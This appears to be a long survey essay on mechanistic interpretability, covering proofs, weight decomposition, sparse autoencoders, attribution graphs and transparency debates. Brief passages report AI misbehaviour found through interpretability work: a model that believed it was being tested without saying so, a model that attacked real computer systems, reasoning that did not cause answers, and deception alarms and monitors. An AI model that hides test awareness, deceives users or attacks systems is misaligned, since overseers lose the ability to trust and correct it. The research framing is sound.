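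Better understanding could also improve the guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, y and z − y, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 1. The minimums of the two terms, taken separately, are 0 and −10, which guarantee only that the score is at least −10. Cancelling y first leaves z, so the score must be at least 0. The researchers raised one guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations by using what they knew about which quantities vary together. Guarantees of this kind also tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

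The main obstacle was the accumulation of what the researchers call "structureless" errors. The explanation replaces each of several matrices in the network with a simple pattern and leaves a small, irregular remainder. The combined effect of these remainders in the actual network is small, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can rule it out. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but they could add up to 1. When the researchers simplified every matrix that determines attention, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

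Yip and colleagues had a similar problem with modular addition. Their account of the rectangles let them bound the error in the hidden layer without trying every sum, but the bounds were 48% to 70%, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%.

Proof length is a demanding test of an explanation, because an explanation that only sounds plausible does not reduce the number of cases to check. But a long proof is weaker evidence that nobody understands the network, since researchers may not have found the right mathematical technique. The networks were also extremely simple, and the researchers say writing the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights.

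### Splitting the weights into parts

Nanda and colleagues found their explanation by noticing waves in the weights. Most networks have no such obvious clue, so researchers have looked for a general method of finding the parts that do separate jobs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the weights themselves.

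Suppose a layer computes h1 = 2·x1 + x2 and h2 = 2·x1 − x2. Each unit depends on both inputs, so we can't match each unit to one input. But we can write the layer's four weights as the sum of two parts, one with only the weights for x1 and the other with only the weights for x2, with zeros elsewhere. When x2 is 0, we can delete the second part without changing the output.

Braun and colleagues look for a short description of the parts that a network uses for each input. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single part. For a given input, an algorithm estimates how much each candidate part influences the output, keeps only the most influential parts, and adjusts them until they reproduce the network's output.

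The researchers tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had hidden units, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms of all three with only a small error. These tests show that it can find mechanisms that span multiple units and layers, but they provide little evidence about networks that may not divide so clearly into separate mechanisms.

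Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, say the original method was also too slow and too sensitive to its settings for practical use. They developed a more robust version and applied it to slightly larger networks. By September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, had demonstrated a related method on Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They link each part of the weights to the features it reads or writes, because there may otherwise be many ways to split the weights.

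*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports results for a language model with 67 million parameters. Its method split 24 of the model's weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position in a text. To check whether the other parts are unimportant, the researchers remove them in many combinations. Removing them all at once would not be enough, because two parts may cancel each other out, in which case the output changes only when one is removed without the other.

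The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 when it ran with only the parts the method marked as important. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The researchers also used an algorithm to search for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unimportant parts. The decomposition held up fairly well after 20 steps of this search but failed badly after 160. The researchers do not think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack, but these failures leave doubt about whether the parts match the model's actual mechanisms.

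The decomposition is also much shorter for a single input than for the whole model. Each part consists of at least 1,536 numbers, so the active parts together contain at least 15 million, over half as many as the 28 million weights they came from. The 205 parts needed at a typical position contain less than 3% as many numbers as there are weights.

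## Whether large models have explanations a person can grasp

The explanations researchers have found for small networks fit on a page. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers are unlikely to find comparable ones for a large model. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. An explanation a person can work with should ideally fit into short-term memory, which limits it to about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model instead.

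The gap is enormous. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of parameters are 1.4 billion times as long as a kilobyte of text.

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to other complex systems. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain what people do by adding up the contributions of their neurons. Models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott take as a sign that studying single components reveals little. They recommend working from the top down, looking for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons.

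### Does a short explanation imply a small model?

The network that adds numbers modulo 113 supports only part of the argument from size. Its weights take up 7.3 million bits, while the formula for its method takes a few hundred. As Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict, anyone who knows the formula can write a tiny program that does the same job. But the network's size was not evidence against the existence of such a formula. Developers know how large a model they had to train to get good results, but not how small a system could get the same results. They may need a large network to discover a method that a small program could then carry out.

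A paragraph is too short to replace the weights of a general-purpose language model. A million unrelated birthdays alone would take up more than a megabyte, or over a thousand paragraphs.

However, an explanation does not have to replace the weights, since one lookup procedure could explain all million answers. The argument from size is therefore much weaker against a paragraph that explains how a model works than against one from which a person could reproduce everything the model does.

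### Principles and manuals

The number of weights in a neural network does not limit how short the principles that explain it can be. A list of a car's roughly 30,000 parts would not explain how it moves, but a short account of the engine would. A piston compresses fuel and air, a spark ignites the mixture, and the expanding gas pushes the piston down and turns a shaft. This account applies to nearly every petrol engine, whatever the shape of its parts. Someone who wants to understand neural networks the way an engineer understands engines is looking for principles of this kind.

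But the principle does not explain why a particular car failed to start this morning. A mechanic needs the manual for that, and it may run to hundreds of pages. The length matters little, because the mechanic only has to read about the ignition system. Suppose a manual for a language model had a million entries, arranged under ten headings with ten subheadings each, and so on for six levels. A reader could find any entry by choosing among ten options six times.

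A person can read a large model's manual one entry at a time only if the entries are largely independent. A million entries can form about 500 billion pairs, and if any pair might interact in an important way, the reader can't understand one entry without considering the others. Whether the manual is usable therefore depends less on its length than on how well the model divides into independent parts.

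Alternatively, the manual could be as long as the model itself, and other AI systems could write it and search it for us. People would then read only the answers to their questions. They would also have to trust the system that searches the manual, which may be as opaque as the model being described.

A person may also need to explain only one behaviour. If a millionth of Kimi K3's parameters were involved when it deceives a user, that would be 2.8 million parameters, about 12 times as many as in the network for modular addition. Finding and explaining them might be enough to build an alarm that goes off when they become active. To show that the model never deceives anyone without setting off the alarm, researchers would need to know enough about the whole network to rule out any other part producing the same behaviour.

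### The cases a summary leaves out

Hendrycks and Hiscott's second objection is that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule gets right. An explanation that summarizes the model, even one much longer than a paragraph, drops these cases first, although they are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that explaining leads learners to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

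The usual measures of accuracy can hide such omissions. Suppose an explanation predicts a model's next token very well, except in one dangerous situation that accounts for one token in a million. If the error there adds 10 to the loss for that token, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, which nobody would notice. Similarly, an explanation that is right about 99.9% of requests would still be wrong a million times a day for a service that handles a billion requests daily.

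Rare dangerous cases are a serious objection to judging explanations by averages, but they may still be explainable. A short description can include a list of exceptions. Dennett's picture of bars with nine flipped dots, for example, can be described as the bars plus a list of those dots. A description of a model with a thousand dangerous exceptions could cover all of them in the same way. The exceptions are hard to find, however, because researchers who study typical inputs may never come across the inputs that produce them.

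### Counting the bits

Some participants in the debate have tried to make the question precise by asking how much of a model's performance a given number of bits of readable text could explain. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters has a loss of 2 per token, measured with natural logarithms, so that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−2, or about 13.5%. Suppose also that a 300-kilobyte manual explains enough of the model's performance to reach a loss of 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8.2%. The manual would have around 50,000 words, the length of a short book. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights would take up 200 gigabytes, almost 700,000 times as much.

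On this framing, whether the model is simple depends on the level of loss. A longer manual should account for more of the performance, and the dispute is about how quickly the loss falls as the manual grows.

Small networks give a rough idea of what to expect. The 67-million-parameter language model that researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere split into parts had a loss of 2.71, though losses on different texts are not strictly comparable. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model of this size can hold about 30 megabytes. The manual would have to reach a lower loss with about a hundredth of that information.

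A manual explaining a model could be much shorter than the model's weights because its readers already know a great deal. The words "the model follows the rules of English spelling" take up about 50 bytes, and a literate reader can supply the rules, whereas a network has to store them. This advantage disappears if the model relies on patterns for which people have no words, since the manual would then have to define every concept from scratch. The calculation therefore does not settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists, who disagree about whether human language can express what models know much more compactly than weights do.

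The part of the performance that the manual covers also matters. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts begun in 2024, Bushnaq points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is a lot worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. A weak model can learn which words are common, but the last few tenths of reduction in loss come from abilities that only the best models have. A manual that reached a loss of 2.5 might explain grammar and common phrases but leave out most of what people pay for.

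### Abilities that no rules capture

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who was asked in 2018 about explaining how a network recognises pedestrians. Hinton said that if there were simple rules for this, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". The remark suggests a more general argument, that programmers already write ordinary software for tasks whose rules they know, so the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that no rules can capture, and therefore nobody can explain them.

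The premise can only mean that no rules short and simple enough for people to understand capture the ability. Taken literally, it is false, because a neural network is itself a set of rules for multiplying and adding, which a computer follows exactly. The narrower claim is plausible for many abilities, because programmers tried for decades to write such rules and failed. But their failure is weaker evidence about what people can recognise in a network that already works. The networks for multiplication modulo 113, for instance, looked messy until somebody listed the numbers in a different order.

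The length of a rule also depends on the terms we state it in. A rule for recognising pedestrians would be too long to grasp if it mentioned only the brightness of individual pixels. It could be much shorter if it mentioned heads, legs and wheels, though each of these would need its own rule about edges and curves. The short explanation of the XOR network likewise depends on having a name for what each hidden unit does.

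Some systems are easy to explain even though no short set of rules reproduces their outputs. Imagine a program that stores a million labelled photographs. It labels a new photograph by finding the five stored ones most similar to it and choosing the most common label among them. Any of the million photographs might affect an answer, so no short list of rules would reproduce all the program's labels. Yet we can describe how it works in two sentences and justify any answer by showing the five photographs behind it. If nobody understood how the program measured similarity, the explanation would fail at that point, but because of the measure, not the number of photographs.

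An ability that rules do not fully capture may therefore still be explainable, but the explanation will probably either be long or refer to a large store of particular cases that it does not list.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A driver, for example, may be unable to say why one parking space seemed better than the next. But Polanyi's observation concerns what people can report about themselves. Researchers studying a network do not have to rely on self-reports, because they can record every activation and rerun the same case with one thing changed.

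### What sparse autoencoders recover

For several years, the sparse autoencoder was the leading tool for finding mechanisms inside large models. Researchers had noticed that many neurons respond to unrelated things. Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts on the same neurons.

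A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this. It has a large dictionary of directions, each a fixed list of numbers, and rewrites the model's activations at one layer as a weighted sum of a few directions. For example, it might rewrite thousands of activations as three times one direction plus twice another. Researchers then look at the texts in which each direction appears, hoping it stands for a single concept such as "Paris" or "question".

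Researchers can test how much such a dictionary misses by replacing the model's activations with the rewritten version and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq estimated that this usually makes a language model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The best result he knew of came from OpenAI, whose dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million entries and left the model about as good as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. These figures are for a single layer, and replacing the activations in several layers could make the predictions worse.

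Published scores often looked much better because they compared the autoencoder with deleting the activations altogether, and almost anything is better than that. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the rewritten activations has a loss of 3, and deleting the activations raises the loss to 13. The autoencoder then scores 91%, because it avoids 10 of the 11 points that deletion adds. But a rise in loss from 2 to 3 means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%.

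A perfect score would not be enough either, since researchers could get one by leaving the activations unchanged. The dictionary has to be both accurate and easier to understand than the activations it replaces. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with Bushnaq about the damage, but guessed that the autoencoders might still be useful and proposed judging them by how much they helped with practical tasks.

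According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described a wider change of strategy by Nanda's team, towards problems on which it could measure its progress directly.

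These results are strong evidence against sparse autoencoders as complete explanations. They are weaker evidence about whether the models have any understandable structure, because a poor choice of dictionary can make an orderly network look chaotic. Bushnaq illustrates this with an imaginary model that represents a thousand animals, each with 50 attributes such as size and furriness. One part of the model looks up facts about elephants. Another uses the size attribute, which applies to houses and economies as well as animals.

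If researchers choose the thousand animals as their dictionary, the part that looks up elephants has one simple connection, but the part that uses size has a thousand small ones, one for each animal. If they choose the 50 attributes, size is simple, but the elephant becomes a mixture of 50 attributes. Putting all 1,050 directions into one dictionary does not help, because the attributes already account for everything that the animals account for, and the dictionary has to divide each activation between the two. Each part of the model is simple when described using the quantities it works with, but no single dictionary shows this for every part. Bushnaq therefore suggests working out from the weights which quantities each part uses, as weight-splitting methods try to do.

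### Legible neurons

Cammarata, who helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, now thinks that researchers misread it and that they can study the neurons directly. He retrained an old image model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

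His results for language models are more tentative. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

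He thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated things developed in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination arbitrary.

Cammarata says the exact percentages depend on where he draws the line between one job and two, and how much weight he gives to weak activity. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He calls the whole account a working hypothesis. If it is correct, large models are far more orderly inside than researchers believed in 2023.

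A catalogue describing every neuron in a large model would not give anyone a short explanation of the model. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, which makes about 3.3 million poles. At ten words per pole, the catalogue would run to 33 million words, or some 330 books of 100,000 words. It would resemble a list of a car's parts with a note on each.

Only some of the neurons matter at any one time. As testingthewaters reports, Goodfire's researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in models with switchable expert blocks, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Leaving those activations out would greatly shorten the explanation of a single answer. But Bushnaq's warning applies here too. If each doubling of a model's size cut the loss by 5%, a loss 2.9% higher would be typical of a model about a third smaller, so the weak activations may contribute more than they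 appear to.

### Explaining one answer at a time

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers also tried to trace how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one specific task. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the researchers took months to find a group of components that seemed responsible, and that these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The explanation had evidently left out other parts of the model involved in the task.

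Anthropic's researchers made the process faster with attribution graphs, which they published in March 2025. An attribution graph shows which features are active for one prompt and how strongly each influences the others and the output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which promoted the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph gave a short explanation of something a large commercial model does, and that explanation correctly predicted the effect of replacing the features.

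The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs covered only part of the computation, because the method replaces part of the model with a more readable approximation and leaves a remainder unexplained. A quarter is far more than someone pessimistic about understanding large models should expect. But the prompts were mostly short and the researchers chose them, so the figure does not mean they understood a quarter of what the model does.

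In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described language models that they had trained to be easier to explain, with most of the weights fixed at zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the parts of these models that performed each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss, and the researchers could trace some of them connection by connection. Making the weights sparser also made the models less capable, though, and the researchers had not managed to keep the models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. Part of the opacity of ordinary models therefore comes from how developers train them, but nobody has shown that a model as capable as today's best could be built without that opacity.

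### Fragments that do not match natural variables

Freeborn argues that even a network that has learned a simple regularity may have no short explanation, because networks often capture real patterns in fragments that do not line up with the variables in which the pattern is simple. He trained a small network on a landscape with ripples, a peak and a crater. The network approximated the landscape with flat facets whose edges fell wherever training happened to put them, and nothing in it corresponded to the height of the peak or the spacing of the ripples.

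The length of an explanation can depend on whether it describes what a network computes or how. Suppose a network with ReLU units has learned to square numbers between 0 and 1 by approximating the curve with n straight segments of equal width, each of which meets the curve at both ends. The largest error is then 1/(4n²), so ten segments give an error of at most 0.0025, and a hundred segments make it a hundred times smaller. A list of the segments gets longer as the network gets more accurate, while the description "it squares the number" stays the same length.

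The short description is also nearly true for inputs between 0 and 1, but it can fail badly outside that range. With ten segments, the last one runs from 0.81 at x = 0.9 to 1 at x = 1, a slope of 1.9. If the network simply extends that segment, its output at x = 2 is 2.9. Someone who knew about the segments would predict this, but someone who believed that the network squares its input would predict 4.

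If large models work in this way, a short explanation will often describe the pattern in the world that a model has learned, but not the steps by which the model uses it. People can use such an explanation to predict how the model will behave on familiar inputs. It is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the risks to be.

Some networks are less fragmented. The circles in the networks for modular addition correspond to a natural way of describing the task, and the features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku match a concept that people have. But a concept with a familiar name may have irregular boundaries in the model that the name doesn't reveal. The Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to steam engines.

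### From mechanisms to readable states

Some newer tools describe in words what a model is representing at a given moment, instead of trying to list its mechanisms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to turn a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours descriptions that include more of it.

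At Anthropic, the researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and the researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than those using the baseline methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

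Each description is about as short as Hendrycks and Hiscott require. But it covers only one list of activations, and a model with 60 layers produces 60,000 such lists in a 1,000-token answer. The descriptions also include what the activations represent but not which weights produced them. The training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction and, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, does not explicitly reward them for being readable or faithful. A description might therefore allow a good reconstruction while containing false statements.

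Anthropic now prioritizes this kind of work. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that over the previous year its interpretability team had moved from seeking a full account of networks towards describing models at several levels of abstraction and doing research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The change came partly from the difficulty of a complete account and partly from urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Anthropic's researchers also increasingly have to find out why models have misbehaved, such as why a model attacked real computer systems, and the answer often depends on what the model was representing when it acted.

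The new priorities are partly in line with the advice of Hendrycks and Hiscott, who had urged researchers to begin with higher-level patterns. These priorities do not show that a full account of a large model is impossible, since a team may put off a project because it is slow. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

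## How to assess a claim that a model is transparent

A claim that a model is transparent is incomplete unless whoever makes it specifies to whom the model is transparent, in what respect, over which inputs, how faithfully the explanation matches the model, and for what purpose. Someone could call Kimi K3 transparent because anyone can download its parameters. They could also call a decision tree transparent because anyone can follow it from its first question to its answer, even if the tree is huge. They could call Claude 3.5 Haiku transparent in yet another sense, because Anthropic's researchers have traced some of the steps by which it names the capital of Texas.

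### Completing the claim

The table completes the claim for each model. The decision tree is an imaginary one with a billion nodes.

| | Kimi K3's published weights | The decision tree | Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a few behaviours traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| To whom? | Anyone who can store and open the file | Anyone who understands the tree's questions | Researchers who can record the model's activations |
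| In what respect? | The value of each parameter | The reasons for a single decision | The main steps behind a few behaviours |
| Over which inputs? | All, since the parameters stay the same | Any input, one at a time | Prompts like those the researchers tried |
| How faithfully? | Exactly | Exactly | Roughly, with an unexplained remainder |
| For what purpose? | Copying, running and modifying the model | Checking or contesting a decision | Predicting and changing those behaviours |

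With the published weights, a hospital can run Kimi K3 on its own computers and confirm that nobody has altered the file, but a doctor cannot use the weights to find out why the model recommended a drug.

If the tree is balanced, a rejected loan applicant could read the roughly 29 questions that led to the decision. But a regulator who asks how the tree treats applicants under 25 needs to know about millions of paths. A program could collect those paths quickly, but the regulator would still have to find a pattern in them. Even a single path explains little if its questions use quantities that mean nothing to the applicant.

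The parts of a claim also constrain each other. For example, the purpose of an explanation determines which prompts it must cover. An explanation used to correct one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistakes about state capitals needs to cover prompts about state capitals, while one used to show that the model never deceives its users needs to cover every prompt.

### Relying on an opaque model

For some purposes, nobody needs to understand the model. In 2018, Durán and Formanek defended a view of this kind for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. On this view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. People trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the retina works. Scientists can gather evidence that a simulation is reliable by comparing its results with known solutions, varying its assumptions,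 looking at the record of similar simulations and drawing on expert knowledge.

The same reasoning applies to neural networks, but much of the evidence has to come from testing. Suppose a network classifies 300 scans without a mistake. If it were wrong about 1% of such scans, the probability of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The test is good evidence that the error rate is below 1% for scans of that kind, but much weaker evidence about scans from a different machine. Scientists who built a simulation on known physics have a further reason to trust it in new conditions, which users of a network usually lack. Duede wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet established such a reason for networks, apart from their past accuracy or an account of their internal logic. Duede also wrote that past accuracy alone falls short of what most sciences require.

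Duede's own defence of opaque models is narrower. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they establish that the ideas are right. In the knot-theory case, the network suggested which geometric properties to look at. The mathematicians constructed knots that violated their first conjecture, then revised it and proved the new version. A misleading suggestion from the network would have wasted their time, but it could not have made a false conjecture true. Duede thinks opacity becomes a problem when people treat the network's output as the finding itself or as the basis for a serious decision, such as a diagnosis.

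Scientists can sometimes justify even an output of this kind independently. If a network predicts the shape of a protein, a laboratory can determine the shape by experiment. But a patient who has to decide about surgery this week may have no comparable check.

### Evidence that links a model to the world

People also use models to understand the world. Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent, limits this understanding more than opacity does.

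Sullivan begins with a completely transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are the other kind. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences. But when Schelling introduced it, nobody had evidence that real families moved for this reason, so it did not explain why any actual city was segregated.

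She then compares equally opaque neural networks. One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need attention, at least on the white skin that makes up most of its training data. Another network received dating-site photographs of two people, one gay and one straight, and had to tell which was which. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

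Schelling's model is a convincing example of transparency without understanding. The comparison of the two networks is less convincing, because critics of the hormone theory had to know that the network used grooming. Unless scientists know which features a network relies on, they cannot tell which links need evidence. Sullivan accepts that they need some high-level knowledge of these features, but thinks indirect methods such as saliency maps can provide enough.

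In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart replies that a good link is not enough. Suppose a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand from the network why the storm occurred, meteorologists would have to know that the network contains an explanation, have good reasons to accept that explanation, and be able to reason with it. Usually they cannot tell whether it contains one. The network may have learned the laws of air flow, or only correlations that predict familiar weather equally well. Beisbart compares these meteorologists to someone who doesn't know the address of a party but trusts that a friend does.

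One team trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the network. But the researchers had designed it around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

Beisbart distinguishes this problem from link uncertainty, since strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations would not show that it contains an explanation. The problem also differs from opacity in Humphreys's sense. Nobody can follow every step of a conventional weather simulation either, but meteorologists know that it contains the equations of fluid motion because programmers put them there. Users of a network lack a description of what it does in terms of temperatures, pressures and forces.

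Beisbart allows that scientists can learn about causes by running an opaque model repeatedly. In one study, a machine-learning model reproduced the recent rise in global temperature only when its input included the effect of human emissions. This suggests that emissions are a cause of the warming, provided the model has learned the right relationship and no other cause changes along with emissions. Scientists need prior knowledge to be sure of both conditions.

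Sullivan and Beisbart disagree less than it seems, because they have different purposes in mind. An opaque model can show that something is possible or suggest what to investigate. It is not enough to explain why a particular storm or illness occurred, even if its accuracy is tested more thoroughly.

### The comparison with human experts

Human experts such as radiologists are opaque in both of Søgaard's senses. Psychologists have found that people's reports about their own reasons are unreliable, and no doctor can list the thousands of past patients who shaped a diagnosis. But a network is easier to test, because researchers can change one detail of the input, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. If a patient suspects that an accent influenced a doctor's decision, nobody can repeat the same consultation without the accent.

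This is a good objection to anyone who rejects a network for being opaque but would let a person make the same decision. It does not make the network transparent, and opacity is only one consideration in choosing between them. Another is how widely errors spread, since a thousand hospitals that use the same network may all make the same mistake, while a doctor's bias affects only that doctor's patients.

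### Testing the method on random weights

When a purpose does require an explanation of the model, the explanation needs testing. One of the most useful tests is to apply the method that produced it to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the method still produces an impressive explanation, a similar explanation of the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned.

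In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. After they randomised the network's weights, some methods still produced plausible maps. A map that outlines a bird may therefore reflect only the edges in the photograph, so looking sensible is not enough to show that a map is accurate. Maps from other methods did change, so the experiments do not show that every saliency method is useless. But they weaken Sullivan's suggestion that such maps provide the high-level knowledge scientists need, unless the method used has passed this test.

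*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to most of the field's methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed related to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a very large number of places without correcting for chance. If researchers test 10,000 places and accept any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, they should expect about 500 false discoveries.

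The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, whose weights the researchers left random. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found activations that correlated with whether a sentence was favourable. Correcting for the number of tests should remove most of these correlations. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and it identified favourable sentences more often than chance. This result is harder to dismiss as coincidence, but the cause is simple. A random network turns "dreadful" and "gripping" into different lists of numbers, and the probe, which is trained even though the network is not, can learn which list goes with which kind of review.

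Researchers should compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a random network, as well as with guessing. Suppose they apply their method to a trained network and to 20 randomised copies. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would score highest only 4.8% of the time (1 in 21). The test takes little compute because the copies don't need to be trained.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

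Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations using a large dictionary of directions. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, made several randomised versions of each, and trained a dictionary on each version. To measure how easy the dictionary entries were to describe, they had a language model write a description of each entry from texts in which it was active. They then showed a language model further texts with some tokens marked, and asked it which marks fitted the description.

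In many settings, especially with larger models, the entries for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. As a further control, the researchers fed the trained model new random numbers each time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The comparison suggests that the high scores come from regularity in the input. In a random transformer, the word "bank" still enters as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers preserve much of this regularity. An entry that responds only to "bank" can be accurately described as "the word bank", but that describes the text rather than anything the model learned.

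Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens set off each entry. In trained models, but not in random ones, entries from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. So the trained models did contain something extra, which the usual score had missed. Heap and colleagues say they have not shown that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features. They mention an earlier study of chess-playing models, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Their result does show that a high average score is not enough to conclude that an autoencoder has found learned computation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) further examines whether the method beats random baselines.

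Controls other than a fully random network are also useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels, or using a copy of the network from partway through training. Each control tests something different. For instance, if a probe for grammar works just as well after researchers randomise the last ten layers, those layers did not create the information the probe uses.

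Failing a random control removes the evidence for an explanation, but an explanation that passes may still be wrong. For example, a probe might find the birthdays of famous people in a trained model and not in a random one, even if the trained model never uses that information to answer questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2026 on models that reason in activations instead of words. In that work, the models' supposed intermediate thoughts often did not cause their answers.

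### When several explanations fit

Experiments that change a network may support more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR perfectly with two hidden layers of three units each. They found many circuits, meaning parts of the network that connect its inputs to its output, that could compute XOR alone. For a single circuit, they also found several ways of assigning logical steps to its units that were consistent with the activations.

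They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that behaves like it. The usual test is the interchange intervention. In the nine-parameter XOR network, inputs 1 and 0 make h2 0 and the output 1. With inputs 1 and 1, h2 is 1. Suppose we copy that 1 into the first run. If h2 cancels a count of two, the output should drop to 0, and it does. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct over many pairs of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms for XOR on their network, and both reached 100%, each in several different places.

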